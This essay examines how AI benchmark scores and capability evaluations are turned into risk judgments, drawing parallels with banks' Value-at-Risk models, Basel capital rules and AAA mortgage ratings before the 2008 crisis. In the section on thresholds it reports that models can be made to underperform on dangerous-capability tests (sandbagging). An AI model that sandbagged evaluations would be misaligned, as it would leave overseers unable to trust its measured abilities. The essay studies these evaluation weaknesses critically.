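# Benchmark-driven AI risk assessment and false confidence in numbers

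## How benchmark scores become judgments of risk

Benchmark-driven risk assessment means judging how dangerous an AI system is from its scores on standard tests and from projections based on past scores. AI developers do this before they release a model, and independent evaluators and government institutes do it to check the developers. Lawmakers have begun to rely on it too. In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025) expect benchmarks to be fundamentally important when the European Union decides which general-purpose models pose a "systemic risk" under its AI Act.

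Banks and their regulators did something similar before 2008. They used statistical models to measure risk and decide how much capital a bank needed, then learned in the crisis that the models had understated the risk. To judge whether numbers could also mislead the people who assess AI risk, one has to know how a test result becomes a decision and what the people involved assume in the process.

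### From tasks to a score

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. GSM8K, for example, consists of school math word problems, and a model earns credit when its final answer exactly matches the right one. "Capability evaluation" is a broader term for any test of what a model can do. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives the example of a trial in which novices attempt a simulation of the core steps of a biological attack, with and without access to a model, to measure how much the model helps.

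Benchmarks use school word problems as a proxy for multi-step mathematical reasoning, and the first assumption in getting from a score to a judgment of risk is that the proxy is a good one. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its users say it measures. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a benchmark that borrows questions from an exam taken without calculators. The examiners picked numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a good score predicts little about problems with larger numbers. For the paper, 29 experts reviewed 445 articles that introduced language-model benchmarks. Only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence of construct validity, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The articles come from academic conferences up to 2024, so the tests that companies now build for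 themselves may be better or worse.

A score can also depend on details that nobody meant to test. In *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025), Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues took 160 harmful requests from a safety benchmark that rewards refusals. They wrote 20 versions of each, changing the format of the instructions but not the harmful content, and tested 11 models on them. For most models the safety score moved by at least 5% between versions, and for one by as much as 20%. These were fairly small models, and scores for the largest commercial ones may vary less. Still, a refusal rate measured with one wording may not hold for others. As a modest remedy, *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) recommends in its checklist that developers report an "observed rate" and keep the word "probability" for calibrated estimates.

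### From scores to a curve

A single score describes one model at one time. To see where the field is heading, analysts fit a scaling curve, a line that relates some measure of AI performance to computing power, data or time. For example, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, December 2026) presents the curve of Anthropic's pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after its first stage of training.

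Analyses of benchmark trends work roughly as in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), which covers 39 models and 14 benchmarks from 2019 to 2025. For each benchmark, the paper takes the highest score any model had reached by each date, fits a straight line and two kinds of S-shaped curve to those points, and keeps whichever fits best. The choice of shape matters a good deal for forecasting because a straight line keeps climbing while an S-curve flattens, though the two can fit the same few years about equally well.

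Curves like these run into a ceiling. Saturation is the state of a benchmark on which the best models score so high that it no longer separates them or bounds their ability. MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, is an example: several leading models have passed 90 on it, and *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 no longer report a score. (They may have other reasons for leaving it out, as the same paper points out.)

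*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) tries to measure benchmark saturation. It divides the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the statistical error of that gap, which gives a ratio R. The saturation index is exp(−R²), which is close to 1 when the gap is small relative to its error. By this measure, 29 of 60 benchmarks showed saturation.

The index itself depends on a judgment about how to count questions. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues use only the square root of the number of questions. If a benchmark has 10,000 questions and the top scores are 92% and 90%, they count it as having 100 questions. The error is then about 4 percentage points and the index is 0.78, which they class as high saturation. With all 10,000 questions counted, the error is 0.4 points and the index is practically zero. When they tested this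 choice, the ranking of benchmarks barely changed, but only 18% of benchmarks stayed in the same class. The count of 29 therefore depends more on this choice than the ranking does.

When models near the top score on a benchmark, analysts replace it with a harder one, so tracking a long-term trend requires combining results from different tests. One way to do this uses item response theory, which is borrowed from the design of school exams. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a web summary of the method, explains that the calculation places models and benchmarks on a common scale, even when each model has taken only some of the tests. Each model receives a single capability number. Extrapolating from these numbers assumes that they still measure the same thing after the tests change, and that whatever drove past progress will continue at the same pace.

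### From a number to a claim about danger

Anthropic fitted a line through the index scores of eight of its models and found that a ninth, Claude Opus 4.7, scored about one point above it, within the trend's error bars. In a comment on the blog post *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a reader quoted this result and concluded that Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger Anthropic model, had probably not sped up the company's research enough to change what the Opus models could do. The reader also noted that if Anthropic had trained Opus 4.7 on Mythos's output, Mythos might be the reason Opus stayed on the line. Opus 4.7's score is consistent with both explanations.

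Claims about danger based on a single score have a similar gap in their reasoning, which differs for high and low scores. An assessor who concludes from a high score on a hacking test that a model could do real damage assumes that success in the laboratory carries over to the real world. Often it does not carry over fully. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes consistent gaps between what benchmarks suggest AI agents can do and the real tasks on which they are reliable.

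An assessor who concludes from a low score that a model is harmless assumes that the test drew out everything the model could do. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that this assumption is never safe, because a test can establish a lower bound on a model's abilities but not an upper bound. Their best evidence comes from CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of buffer overflows, a common type of software flaw. When a research effort called Project Naptime gave the same model better supporting software, the model exploited 71% of them at the first attempt and all of them when it could try several times.

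Barnett and Thiergart allow one exception in principle for human misuse, where an evaluator needs to find only what an attacker could find. A well-equipped evaluator with privileged access might manage that, but they think current evaluations fall well short. Their objection applies most strongly to rule-outs, the arguments that a model lacks a dangerous ability because it failed tests that a dangerous model would pass.

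### From a claim to a decision

Most leading developers have said in advance how they will act on such claims. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer or regulator has said stronger safeguards are required. One example from the Frontier Model Forum is the ability to help people with basic technical backgrounds create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), 12 companies published or updated frameworks for managing such risks in 2025. Several companies also released models with extra safeguards that year because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices trying to develop biological weapons.

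A threshold works only if it gives warning before a model becomes dangerous. Barnett and Thiergart say this assumes both that dangerous abilities have milder precursors that evaluators can measure and that evaluators will notice them in time. If little progress separates a precursor from the dangerous ability, a model can gain both between two rounds of tests. A single improvement in training might also produce both at once.

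Thresholds also give people a reason to care about the number itself. Goodhart's law is the tendency of a measure to become less useful once people are rewarded for changing it. For example, a developer who trains a model on questions much like those in a benchmark may raise its score a lot without improving its general ability much. On tests of dangerous abilities, developers have an incentive to lower the score, because a low score lets them avoid extra safeguards. Eriksson and colleagues cite research showing that developers can program models to underperform on tests, which is called sandbagging.

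Banks use the term "model risk" for the risk of loss or harm from relying on a model that is wrong or is used for a purpose it does not fit. "Model" here means a method of calculation, not an AI system. A bank runs model risk, for example, when it uses a formula built for ordinary trading days to decide whether it would survive a panic. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) states that a sound model with accurate outputs can still carry high model risk if people misapply it. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) adds that nothing in the discipline of managing model risk is "intrinsically financial", and that it applies wherever an institution delegates important decisions to a model. Similarly, a benchmark meant for ranking research models can be sound and still be a poor basis for declaring one safe.

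### False confidence

False confidence occurs when presenting evidence as a number makes people more certain about a risk than the evidence supports. The definition excludes a commentator who is sure of disaster without any figures, because that overconfidence has some other cause.

False confidence differs from ordinary error because it depends on how certainty compares with the evidence at the time, not on what happens later. An assessor who declares a model safe after one weak test has false confidence even if the model turns out to be harmless. A forecaster who puts the chance of an accident at 10%, on good grounds, has done nothing wrong if the accident happens.

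Giving a startling number is not false confidence if the writer is frank about its weakness. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* asked what would follow if AI time horizons, the length of task that a model completes half the time, doubled every month. Starting from 87 hours, seven doublings give 11,136 hours, or more than five years of full-time human work, by the end of 2026. It called this unlikely, though not impossible, and warned that the pace could change. The figure looks exact, but it is no more reliable than the guess about monthly doubling. A reader who repeated it as a forecast, without the "if", would have false confidence in an alarming prediction.

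Benchmark scores can create false reassurance as easily as false alarm. Anyone who took GPT-4 Turbo's 5% score as proof that the model could not exploit buffer overflows would have been badly wrong, despite relying on a respectable benchmark.

### The crisis of 2007 and 2008

Average home prices in the United States more than doubled between 1998 and 2006, according to Weinberg's *The Great Recession and Its Aftermath*. Lenders offered "subprime" mortgages to people with weak credit, pooled the loans, and sold investors securities that were paid from the borrowers' repayments. Investors considered the best-protected securities low-risk, partly because other securities would absorb the first losses. Duca's *Subprime Mortgage Crisis* notes that many measures of loan quality came from older and safer kinds of mortgage. While prices rose, a borrower in trouble could sell the house or borrow more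 against it. Then prices fell, eventually by more than a fifth, and losses spread to whoever held the securities. New Century, a leading subprime lender, went bankrupt in April 2007. In 2008 the investment bank Bear Stearns had to sell itself to JPMorgan Chase with the Federal Reserve's help, and the government seized the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. In September Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy, and a day later the Federal Reserve stepped in to support the insurer AIG. US output fell by 4.3% from peak to trough, and unemployment reached 10%.

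The *Turner Review*, the British regulator's 2009 inquiry into the financial crisis, put part of the blame on reliance on numbers. Banks and regulators had relied on Value-at-Risk, which estimates likely losses from past price movements. The review concluded that mathematical sophistication had given "false assurance" that plainer warning signs, such as rapid growth in lending, could safely be ignored. Stanovsky and colleagues use the same phrase for what regulation by AI benchmark might produce. The economist Jon Danielsson went further in an article partly reprinted in Naked Capitalism's *The myth of the riskometer* (2009). He rejected the premise of much financial regulation, that risk can be accurately measured, and preferred cruder tools such as limits on borrowing. But the *Turner Review* also blamed heavy borrowing, the growth of finance and dependence on short-term funding, any of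 which could have done great damage even with better mathematics. How much the numbers themselves contributed is harder to determine and differs from one part of the crisis to another.

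## Banks' own risk models in capital rules

From the late 1990s, regulators let large banks calculate the Value-at-Risk (VaR) of their own trading desks, and a formula turned the result into the minimum capital they had to hold. Capital here means shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors and other lenders lose anything. A bank that measured less risk could hold less capital, or take larger positions with the same amount.

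### How banks compute VaR

Value at risk (VaR) is the loss that a bank expects its portfolio not to exceed over a set period, with a set probability such as 99%. The simplest way to compute it is to work out what the bank's current positions would have gained or lost on each of the last 250 trading days, which is about a year. The one-day 99% VaR is the loss that only 1% of those daily results exceeded, so it lies near the third-worst result. A quicker method uses the history only to estimate the standard deviation of the daily results, a measure of how widely they vary. If the results follow a normal distribution with an average near zero, the 99% VaR is about 2.33 standard deviations.

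The 99% VaR marks where the worst 1% of days begins. It does not measure how bad those days get, which can matter more. A position that gains 1 with probability 99.2% and loses 1,000 with probability 0.8% has less than a 1% chance of any loss, so its 99% VaR shows no loss. Yet its expected result is 0.992 × 1 − 0.008 × 1,000, or about −7. If the possible loss were a million, the expected result would drop to about −8,000 and the VaR would stay the same.

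If two desks at the same bank each take one such position, and the results are independent, both positions gain with probability 0.992², or 98.4%. At least one loses with probability 1.6%, usually while the other gains, for a combined result of −999. Because 1.6% is more than 1%, VaR rises from nothing for one position to 999 for the pair, though the pair is only about twice as dangerous. A bank that approved trades desk by desk on their VaR would have accepted both.

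The numbers are invented, but the pattern is fairly common. Anyone who sells insurance against rare events collects small, steady premiums and occasionally makes a very large payment.

### The 1996 amendment

The Basel Committee, in which banking supervisors from the main financial centres agree on common standards, proposed a standard formula for trading risks in April 1993. Banks asked to use their own models instead, and the Committee agreed. One reason regulators might want this, according to *Basel III C* (McNamara, Braun-Munzinger and Metrick, 2014), is that a rule imposed from outside can crowd out a bank's efforts to build its own risk system.

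Under the rules described in the Basel Committee's *Overview of the Amendment to the Capital Accord to incorporate market risks* (1996), a bank had to compute VaR every day at the 99% level, using a price shock equivalent to ten trading days and at least one year of data. Its capital charge was the higher of the previous day's VaR and three times the average daily VaR over the preceding sixty business days.

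Suppose a bank's one-day VaR is steady at $10 million. The Committee let banks scale a one-day figure up to ten days, usually by multiplying it by the square root of ten, which gives $31.6 million. Three times that is about $95 million. The previous day's VaR matters only if it exceeds three times its recent average.

The Committee required the multiplier of three partly because it did not fully trust the models. It noted that market prices often have "fat tails", meaning that extreme moves happen more often than the normal distribution implies; that volatilities and correlations can change abruptly; and that models cannot adequately capture exceptional events. Some banks replied that their models were precise enough to need no multiplier. The Committee kept it, calling three "appropriate and reasonable", but gave no calculation for it.

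The banks also won a change in how they combined risks across markets. The 1995 draft would have required them to add up the value at risk (VaR) for interest rates, exchange rates, shares and commodities, as if all four could go wrong together. The final version let them take account of gains in one market offsetting losses in another, provided that supervisors accepted their method and that they tested how stable the correlations were.

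Banks allowed to use their own models faced two further checks, backtesting and stress testing. In backtesting, a bank compared its VaR with daily changes in its portfolio's value, and poor results raised the multiplier above three. The stress-testing programme had to be comprehensive, according to GlobalCapital's *Stress Testing*. The Committee's earlier proposal, *An internal model-based approach to market risk capital requirements*, divided the stress scenarios into ones that needed no simulation by the bank, ones that did, and ones that the bank devised to suit its own portfolio. However, the capital formula used only VaR, so a large loss in a stress test did not automatically raise a bank's capital requirement.

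A contributor to *Panel Discussion*, a collection of expert statements, pointed out that the amendment did not define a good model. It named the categories of risk a model had to cover and was most explicit about the bank's internal procedures. In the United States, the rule in the Federal Register (1996) required, rather than merely allowed, any bank with significant exposure to market risk to measure it with its own VaR model.

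### Faults in the measure

By 2007 these rules produced very small capital requirements. The *Turner Review* cites four banks whose capital requirements for market risk were between 0.1% and 1.1% of trading assets. At the bank with the lowest figure, trading assets made up 57% of all assets, but market risk accounted for 4% of the capital requirement. A low percentage can be reasonable, because banks offset many trading positions against each other. But from about 2003 many banks' assets had grown much faster than their capital, without a similar rise in VaR relative to capital. The review concluded that VaR had been faulty and recommended that regulators increase capital requirements for trading severalfold.

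One fault was that many banks estimated VaR from only about twelve months of prices, so their estimates in spring 2007 were based on a calm year. The Committee had warned in 1996 that a short window could produce a very low measure of risk if it coincided with an unusually long stable period. It still set the minimum at one year, because estimates from a longer window respond slowly when markets change.

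More data would probably not have been enough, since the models also gave extreme events too little weight. Under a normal distribution, a one-day loss of five standard deviations should happen about once in 14,000 years. During the crisis, prices often moved by amounts that the models, even those with longer histories, had treated as practically impossible. The review proposed adding stress tests that go beyond the losses a model rates as probable. It acknowledged that there is no mathematical way to decide how severe such a test should be.

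The models also left out the effects of banks' trades on one another. VaR models are based on the assumptions that the user is too small to move the market and that other firms act independently. *VaR Is From Mars, Capital Is From Venus* (Finger, 2009) describes a 2005 case in which both assumptions failed. Many investors had taken opposite positions in two slices of an index of credit derivatives, which are contracts that pay out when companies default. Prices of the two slices normally moved closely together, so the investors seemed to be collecting a premium while protected against losses. In May some of them closed their positions, probably after downgrades of Ford and General Motors. This pushed the two prices apart and caused losses for everyone still in the trade, which led more investors to close their positions. No model based on past prices would have predicted losses of that size,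 but the dealers who arranged the trades could see how many customers were making the same bet.

Measured risk may be lowest when real risk is highest. VaR estimates of risk were low in spring 2007, a few months before the crisis. This can be more than bad luck, because banks change their behaviour in response to the measure.

Suppose a bank may hold positions in inverse proportion to measured volatility. In a calm period volatility halves, and the bank doubles its position. Other banks do the same. Their buying supports prices and makes the market easier to trade in, which keeps measured volatility low and permits more buying. Then confidence falls, and volatility rises to four times its calm level. The bank may now hold only a quarter of its position, and it must sell the rest while its competitors are selling for the same reason. The sales push prices down and volatility up, which tightens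 the limit again. The sixty-day average in the capital formula slows this process, and a bank can raise new capital instead of selling, although new capital is hard to find in a panic.

Lenders strengthened the cycle by raising haircuts, the share of a security's value they hold back as protection when they lend against it. They set haircuts partly from VaR-based measures of volatility. The *Turner Review* shows typical haircuts on asset-backed securities rising from 3–5% in April 2007 to 50–60% in August 2008. An investor who had been able to borrow at least 95 against securities worth 100 could then borrow at most 50, and had to raise the difference elsewhere or sell.

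Before the crash, banks' VaR models failed to show the danger, and so did market prices. The price of insurance against bank defaults suggested that risk was historically low.

The review's last objection applies to any method that estimates risk from past prices. Statisticians can learn about a fixed population from a random sample, but people, firms and rules change, so past prices may not be a sample of today's market. If so, some of what banks called risk was uncertainty that nobody could assign a probability to. Better data would not fix this, and the review concluded that a government rescue may be the only defence in extreme circumstances.

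### Was VaR misused?

Finger, who worked for RiskMetrics, a company that supplied risk models to banks, argued in reply to the *Turner Review* that VaR does a limited job well. It forecasts the possible loss on today's portfolio over a day to a month, and anyone can check the forecast afterwards. At the 99% level, losses should exceed VaR on two or three days a year. During the financial crisis in 2008, Bank of America had two such days and the Swiss bank UBS had 50.

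UBS had used five years of data and given every day equal weight, so its estimates barely reacted as markets became more volatile. Bank of America had recently begun to update its data more often. Finger concludes that long data windows, which the review called for, caused the underestimates. On this view, keeping up with changes in volatility matters more than fat tails and should come before choosing the shape of the tail.

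Finger traces the worst errors to how banks represented their holdings in the model. Some entered a complex mortgage security as if it were a corporate bond with the same credit rating, so the model calculated the risk of the bond instead of the security the bank owned.

Finger concedes the critics' point about using VaR to set capital. Capital has to keep a bank in business for quarters or years, so a two-week horizon is too short. A good short-term risk forecast should also fall in calm markets and rise in rough ones, but a capital requirement that does the same encourages banks to grow in booms and forces them to shrink in busts. Finger therefore sees a strong case for dropping multiples of VaR from the capital rules, "not because VaR fails to perform as advertised, but because it succeeds".

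This distinction is sound, and it largely settles the dispute about data windows. A trader estimating tomorrow's risk should give most weight to recent days, while a regulator who wants a bank to survive the next crisis should give weight to data from the last one. The 1996 rules used one number for both purposes, and the one-year minimum window was a compromise between them.

The reply is weaker as a defence of VaR. Two banks from opposite ends of the range are not much evidence, and a count of bad days doesn't measure how bad they were. The position in the worked example would lose on about two days in 250, like Bank of America's portfolio, so it would pass the backtest despite losing 1,000 each time. Finger also agrees that VaR models missed the effects of banks on one another, which is the more serious criticism. Banks had asked for the misuse themselves, since they wanted their own models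 in the capital rules and complained that the multiplier was too high.

### What happened when estimates set capital

Finger and the *Turner Review* argue about the quality of the models. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) tests whether banks reported the best estimates they had. It uses loans in Germany and examines estimates of default risk rather than VaR. In 2007 the new Basel II rules let banks use their own models for ordinary loans as well. The key input was the probability that a borrower would default within a year, and a lower probability meant the bank had to hold less capital.

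Only 45 of the 1,603 banks in the data chose this approach, mostly large ones. They could not switch all their loans at once, because supervisors had to approve the models one portfolio at a time. For several years, the same bank's estimates determined the capital requirement for some of its loans but not yet for others. Because banks estimated default probabilities for both groups, the researchers could compare them. They used Germany's central credit register, which covers loans of at least €1.5 million, for the years 2008 to 2012.

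| Loans from the 45 banks | Estimate set capital | Estimate did not yet set capital |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimated probability of default | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Actual default rate (range over the years) | 2.1–3.0% | 1.9–2.6% |
| Average interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

The loans with lower estimated risk defaulted more often. The two groups could have contained different kinds of borrowers, so the main test uses firms that borrowed from two or more of these banks, where one bank had already moved its loan to the firm into the new system and another had not. Both banks were estimating the chance that the same firm would default within the year, so their estimates should have been similar, but the estimates used to set capital were 22% to 29% lower. This reduced the capital required for a typical loan by 12.5% to 17.5%.

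The gap between estimates and outcomes was widest for the loans that seemed safest. In the quarter of loans with the lowest estimates, banks reported an average default probability of 0.06%, but 0.53% defaulted. Understating an estimate also reduces required capital most for such loans, because the capital formula is steepest there. Behn and colleagues calculate that if the banks had used actual default rates, they would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital, 76% more than the rules required for the unsecured part of these loans.

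This evidence does not prove that anyone cheated, because a version of the winner's curse could also explain it. Banks' models make errors in both directions, and the bank whose model is too optimistic about a firm is most likely to offer it a loan. That bank's new loans will then have risk estimates that are too low, even if every estimate was honest. The timing fits this explanation fairly well. When an existing loan moved into the new system, its estimate did not change, and the errors were larger for loans made in the year after the reform than in the year before.

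If a bank honestly thought a firm was safer than its competitors did, it would be expected to charge less interest, but these banks charged the same firm more when the loan was in the new system. The researchers had to infer the interest rates from other records, and could do so for only a small part of the sample. However, for the same firm in the same year, banks with less capital to spare reported lower probabilities of default, which also suggests that incentives affected the estimates. The most likely explanation is that banks used their discretion to save capital, perhaps by leaving out unfavourable information that is hard to verify, such as doubts about a firm's managers.

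Supervisors were closely involved but missed that the approved models put the overall level of risk too low. They had hundreds of models to check, looked at them one at a time, and did not see the interest rates. The approved models were slightly better than the others at telling which borrowers would default, so a supervisor who tested only how well they ranked borrowers would have been reassured.

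Behn and colleagues compare the result to Goodhart's law, which could also undermine tests of dangerous AI abilities. The German case shows why a fixed safety margin, like the multiplier of three for VaR, may not be enough. A fixed margin can cover ordinary errors, but here the error grew when capital was scarce, which is when a bank is least able to absorb losses. The banks with the new models also increased their lending by about 9% relative to the others, so the understated risks became a larger part of the system.

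### What replaced VaR

The first repair came soon after the crisis, in the Basel Committee's *Revisions to the Basel II market risk framework* (2009). The Committee acknowledged that the rules based on the 1996 amendment did not capture some key risks, and added requirements on top of VaR. One was a second VaR calculation, which applies prices from a turbulent period to the bank's current positions.

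The Committee then carried out the Fundamental Review of the Trading Book (FRTB). The resulting standard, the Basel Committee's *Minimum capital requirements for market risk* (2019), replaces VaR with expected shortfall as the basis of the model-based charge. Expected shortfall is the average loss in the worst cases, here the worst 2.5%. For the position that gains 1 or loses 1,000, it is about 319, and for two such positions it is exactly twice as much, about 639. The 99% VaR jumped from zero for one position to 999 for two.

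Expected shortfall still depends on an estimate of how likely large losses are, and the historical data may not contain any. The new rules partly address this by calibrating the measure to a period of stress. They also test whether the profits and losses in a bank's risk model match those from its actual pricing, and they require extra capital for risks with too few real prices to model. Finger proposed something similar in 2009. The backtests still use VaR.

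At the end of 2026 these rules are in force in only some places. The European Commission has delayed them for three years to see what the United States and Britain do with the same standards, according to Reuters' *EU delays bank risk capital framework by three years, awaiting US, standards* (2026). Bautzer and Wilkes (2026) reported in May, in *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal*, that the American proposal had no deadline. The final European text is still open, and Wilkes (2026) reported on December 3, in *EC likely to ditch standardised rebate in final FRTB reforms*, that dealers want it to give them credit for diversification across asset classes. Banks won much the same concession for their own models in 1996.

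Where the rules do apply, banks can choose between their own models and a standard formula, and some have given up on the models. Wood (2026), in *Already under FRTB, some banks hope for modelling reprieve*, reported that Bank of Montreal and UBS both chose the formula. Wilkes (2026), in *FRTB revamp won’t restore models to past glory, risk managers say*, reported in November that risk managers expected the planned softening of the rules to increase the use of models only slightly.

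Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2025), in *Model-Based Capital Regulation*, would welcome simpler rules. They favour strong capital requirements and leverage ratios, which limit a bank's total assets relative to its capital regardless of how risky its models rate those assets. They also warn that national regulators weigh stability against the competitiveness of their own banks. Europe's decision to wait for the United States and the United Kingdom is consistent with that warning.

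Simple rules can also distort what banks hold, however. The 1988 Basel Accord used fixed weights that treated mortgages as half as risky as other loans. *Panel Discussion* cites evidence that banks responded by moving from other loans into mortgages, which were riskier than the weights implied. Banks could do this without shading any estimates, because the weights were public and they could buy more of the assets whose risk the rule understated.

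## AAA ratings on mortgage securities

Before the crisis, banks could also reduce their capital requirements by holding securities with high credit ratings. A credit rating is a grade for the risk that a borrower or security will fail to pay, and AAA is the highest grade. The three main rating agencies are Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch. Moody's alone rated $4.7 trillion of mortgage securities between 2000 and 2007, according to *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis*, a staff report from the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the official US inquiry into the crisis.

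Many investors had to buy securities that met a minimum rating. *The Credit Crisis as a Problem in the Sociology of Knowledge* (MacKenzie, 2011) cites a survey in which 74% of American fund managers faced such a requirement. MacKenzie, a sociologist, interviewed 77 traders, modellers, rating-agency staff and others to find out how they had judged the securities at the centre of the crisis.

### Pools and layers

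A bank that pools home loans sets up a trust or similar entity to buy them, and divides investors' claims on the repayments into layers called tranches. Losses fall on the lowest layer first and reach each higher layer only after the one below it is wiped out, so the top layer is the last to lose money. Investors in lower layers earn more interest in return for the extra risk.

Suppose a pool contains 100 loans of equal size, each with a 5% chance of default, and the top layer loses money if more than 20 default. If defaults are independent, like coin tosses, the chance of a loss is about one in 50 million. Suppose instead that 32% of borrowers default in a bad year, which has a 10% chance of happening, and 2% default in any other year. Each loan still has a 5% chance of default, because 0.1 × 32% + 0.9 × 2% = 5%. But almost every bad year brings more than 20 defaults, so the top layer now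 has about a 10% chance of a loss. An investor who knew only each loan's exact chance of default could not tell which of the two pools they had bought.

S&P originally handled this problem by giving a layer an AAA rating only if it would survive defaults on the scale of the Great Depression. In MacKenzie's example, if that meant 10% of ordinary mortgages defaulting, the equivalent for a pool of risky subprime loans might be 40%. About four-fifths of a typical subprime security still qualified as AAA, because the lower layers and some further reserves protected that portion.

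### The Gaussian copula

Modellers who worked on company debt preferred to calculate how likely defaults were to happen together. The Gaussian copula is a formula that combines the default probabilities of many borrowers into a single distribution of possible losses, using the normal distribution, or bell curve. In its simplest version each borrower has a score:

score = √ρ × M + √(1 − ρ) × Z

M represents the state of the economy and is the same for every borrower. Z is the borrower's own luck. Both are drawn at random from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. A borrower defaults if the score falls below a cut-off, which is −1.645 for a 5% chance of default. The correlation, ρ, determines how much the economy affects the score. If ρ is zero, defaults are independent, and if it is one, borrowers with the same cut-off either all default or all pay.

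Changing the correlation leaves the average number of defaults the same but greatly changes the chance of extreme losses. In a very large pool of loans that each have a 5% chance of default, the chance that more than half default is about 0.13% with a correlation of 0.3 and 3.3% with a correlation of 0.8. A layer that loses money only in that event is about 25 times as likely to lose money at the higher correlation.

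*The Formula That Killed Wall Street* (MacKenzie and Spears, 2014) traces the model to Oldrich Vasicek, a probability theorist who developed it between 1987 and 1991 for pools of company loans. Vasicek had almost no data on how closely companies' fortunes were linked, and chose the most familiar mathematical assumptions. David X. Li later extended the approach to model when each company would default. He borrowed a technique that actuaries had applied to married couples, since the death of one spouse can raise the other's risk of dying. In February 2009, *Wired* magazine wrote that Li's formula had "devastated the global economy".

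### Securities made from other securities

A collateralised debt obligation (CDO) applies the same layering to a pool of other debts. Early CDOs held company bonds and loans. In the 2000s banks increasingly filled them with layers of mortgage securities, often ones rated BBB, which is near the bottom of the "investment grade" range that cautious funds may buy. BBB layers had been hard to sell, so banks used new CDOs to buy them. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's final report quotes a banker as saying that they "created the investor". The agencies rated most of each CDO AAA.

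Suppose each pool of 100 loans in the earlier example also has a middle layer, which absorbs the losses from the 11th default to the 20th. A bad year wipes it out, so it has about a 10% chance of failing. Now put the middle layers of 100 such pools into a CDO whose top layer loses money if more than 20 of them fail. If the middle layers fail independently, the chance of that is about 0.08%. If bad years hit the whole country at once, they all fail together, and the top layer is as likely to lose money as a single middle layer, about 10%.

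MacKenzie compares the default rates that S&P assumed in its software for rating CDOs with what happened to subprime mortgage securities issued from 2005 to 2007:

| Original rating | Assumed chance of default within three years (June 2006) | Share in default by July 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| AAA | 0.008% | 0.10% |
| AA | 0.042% | 8.16% |
| A | 0.088% | 29.21% |
| BBB | 0.488% | 56.10% |
| BBB− | 0.881% | 66.67% |

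The AAA layers defaulted about 12 times as often as S&P had assumed, but still only one in a thousand defaulted. *Mortgage-Backed Securities and the Financial Crisis of 2008* (Ospina and Uhlig, 2018) found that AAA mortgage securities had lost 2.3% on average by 2013. For subprime AAA securities the figure was only 0.42%, according to a passage quoted in *The AAA tranche of subprime science, revisited* (2018). Ospina and Uhlig conclude that the agencies' errors on AAA securities were modest, and they question whether bad ratings of mortgage securities were a major cause of the crisis.

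Their data cover mortgage securities, but the worst AAA failures were in the CDOs built from them. By 2009, about 30% of the CDOs of this type issued in 2005 and more than 80% of those issued in 2007 had suffered an "event of default", which usually meant that their assets were no longer worth enough to cover the layers originally rated AAA. Citigroup wrote down $34.1 billion on such CDOs and AIG $33.2 billion. The losses were this large because the CDOs held the layers that failed most often (see the BBB rows of the table), and these layers failed together.

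### Two groups of raters

MacKenzie traces much of the error to how the agencies divided the work. One group rated mortgage securities using Depression scenarios and borrower data, while another rated CDOs using Gaussian copula software designed for company debt. When CDOs began to include mortgage securities, the CDO group accepted the first group's ratings and treated each security much like a company bond.

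A company bond carries its own risks, such as a failed product, and a varied pool of bonds spreads them out. A mortgage security has already spread the equivalent risks across many borrowers in different regions. The main remaining risk is a national fall in house prices, which adding more mortgage securities does little to reduce. In effect, the agencies gave credit for the same diversification twice, although each group was following its usual practice.

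The CDO group also needed a correlation. S&P had assumed 0.3 for companies in the same industry, partly because this gave results similar to an older rule of thumb, and it used 0.3 for mortgage securities too. Moody's assumed a similar value. One interviewee told MacKenzie that a correlation of 0.5 would have made CDOs of BBB mortgage layers unprofitable to build.

MacKenzie found no clear evidence that the agencies chose a low correlation to win business. S&P chose 0.3 in 2001, when these CDOs held a wider mix of assets. That looked cautious, because one estimate from losses between 1995 and 2002 put the correlation between pools of American mortgages at 0.06. But those losses came from good times, when house prices rose even through the one mild recession. The Turner Review found the same weakness in banks' VaR estimates.

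Around 2006, some CDO specialists at one agency tried another method out of curiosity. They applied Vasicek's version of the Gaussian copula to the mortgages themselves to calculate how often the BBB layers would fail together, and got a correlation of about 0.8. They never wrote it up, because the method was simplistic and rating these CDOs was not their job. This account comes from one of the specialists, and hindsight may have influenced it. If it is accurate, it seriously weakens the claim that the formula was to blame, because the same formula gave a much more alarming answer when applied to the loans.

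The agencies did examine the underlying debts when they rated CDOs made from layers of other company-debt CDOs. A single group was responsible for both stages of those ratings. The stricter method left less profit for the banks, and the market for these CDOs stayed much smaller.

Banks had similar divisions. At Morgan Stanley, a group of traders who expected trouble in the mortgage market bought $2 billion of insurance against defaults on BBB mortgage layers. To cover the premiums, they sold insurance on at least $16 billion of AAA layers of CDOs made up largely of the same kind of BBB layers. If their forecast was right, the supposedly safe AAA layers were in danger too. The trade lost $9 billion. MacKenzie thinks a correlation specialist elsewhere in the bank would have seen the problem immediately.

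### Whether users believed the formula

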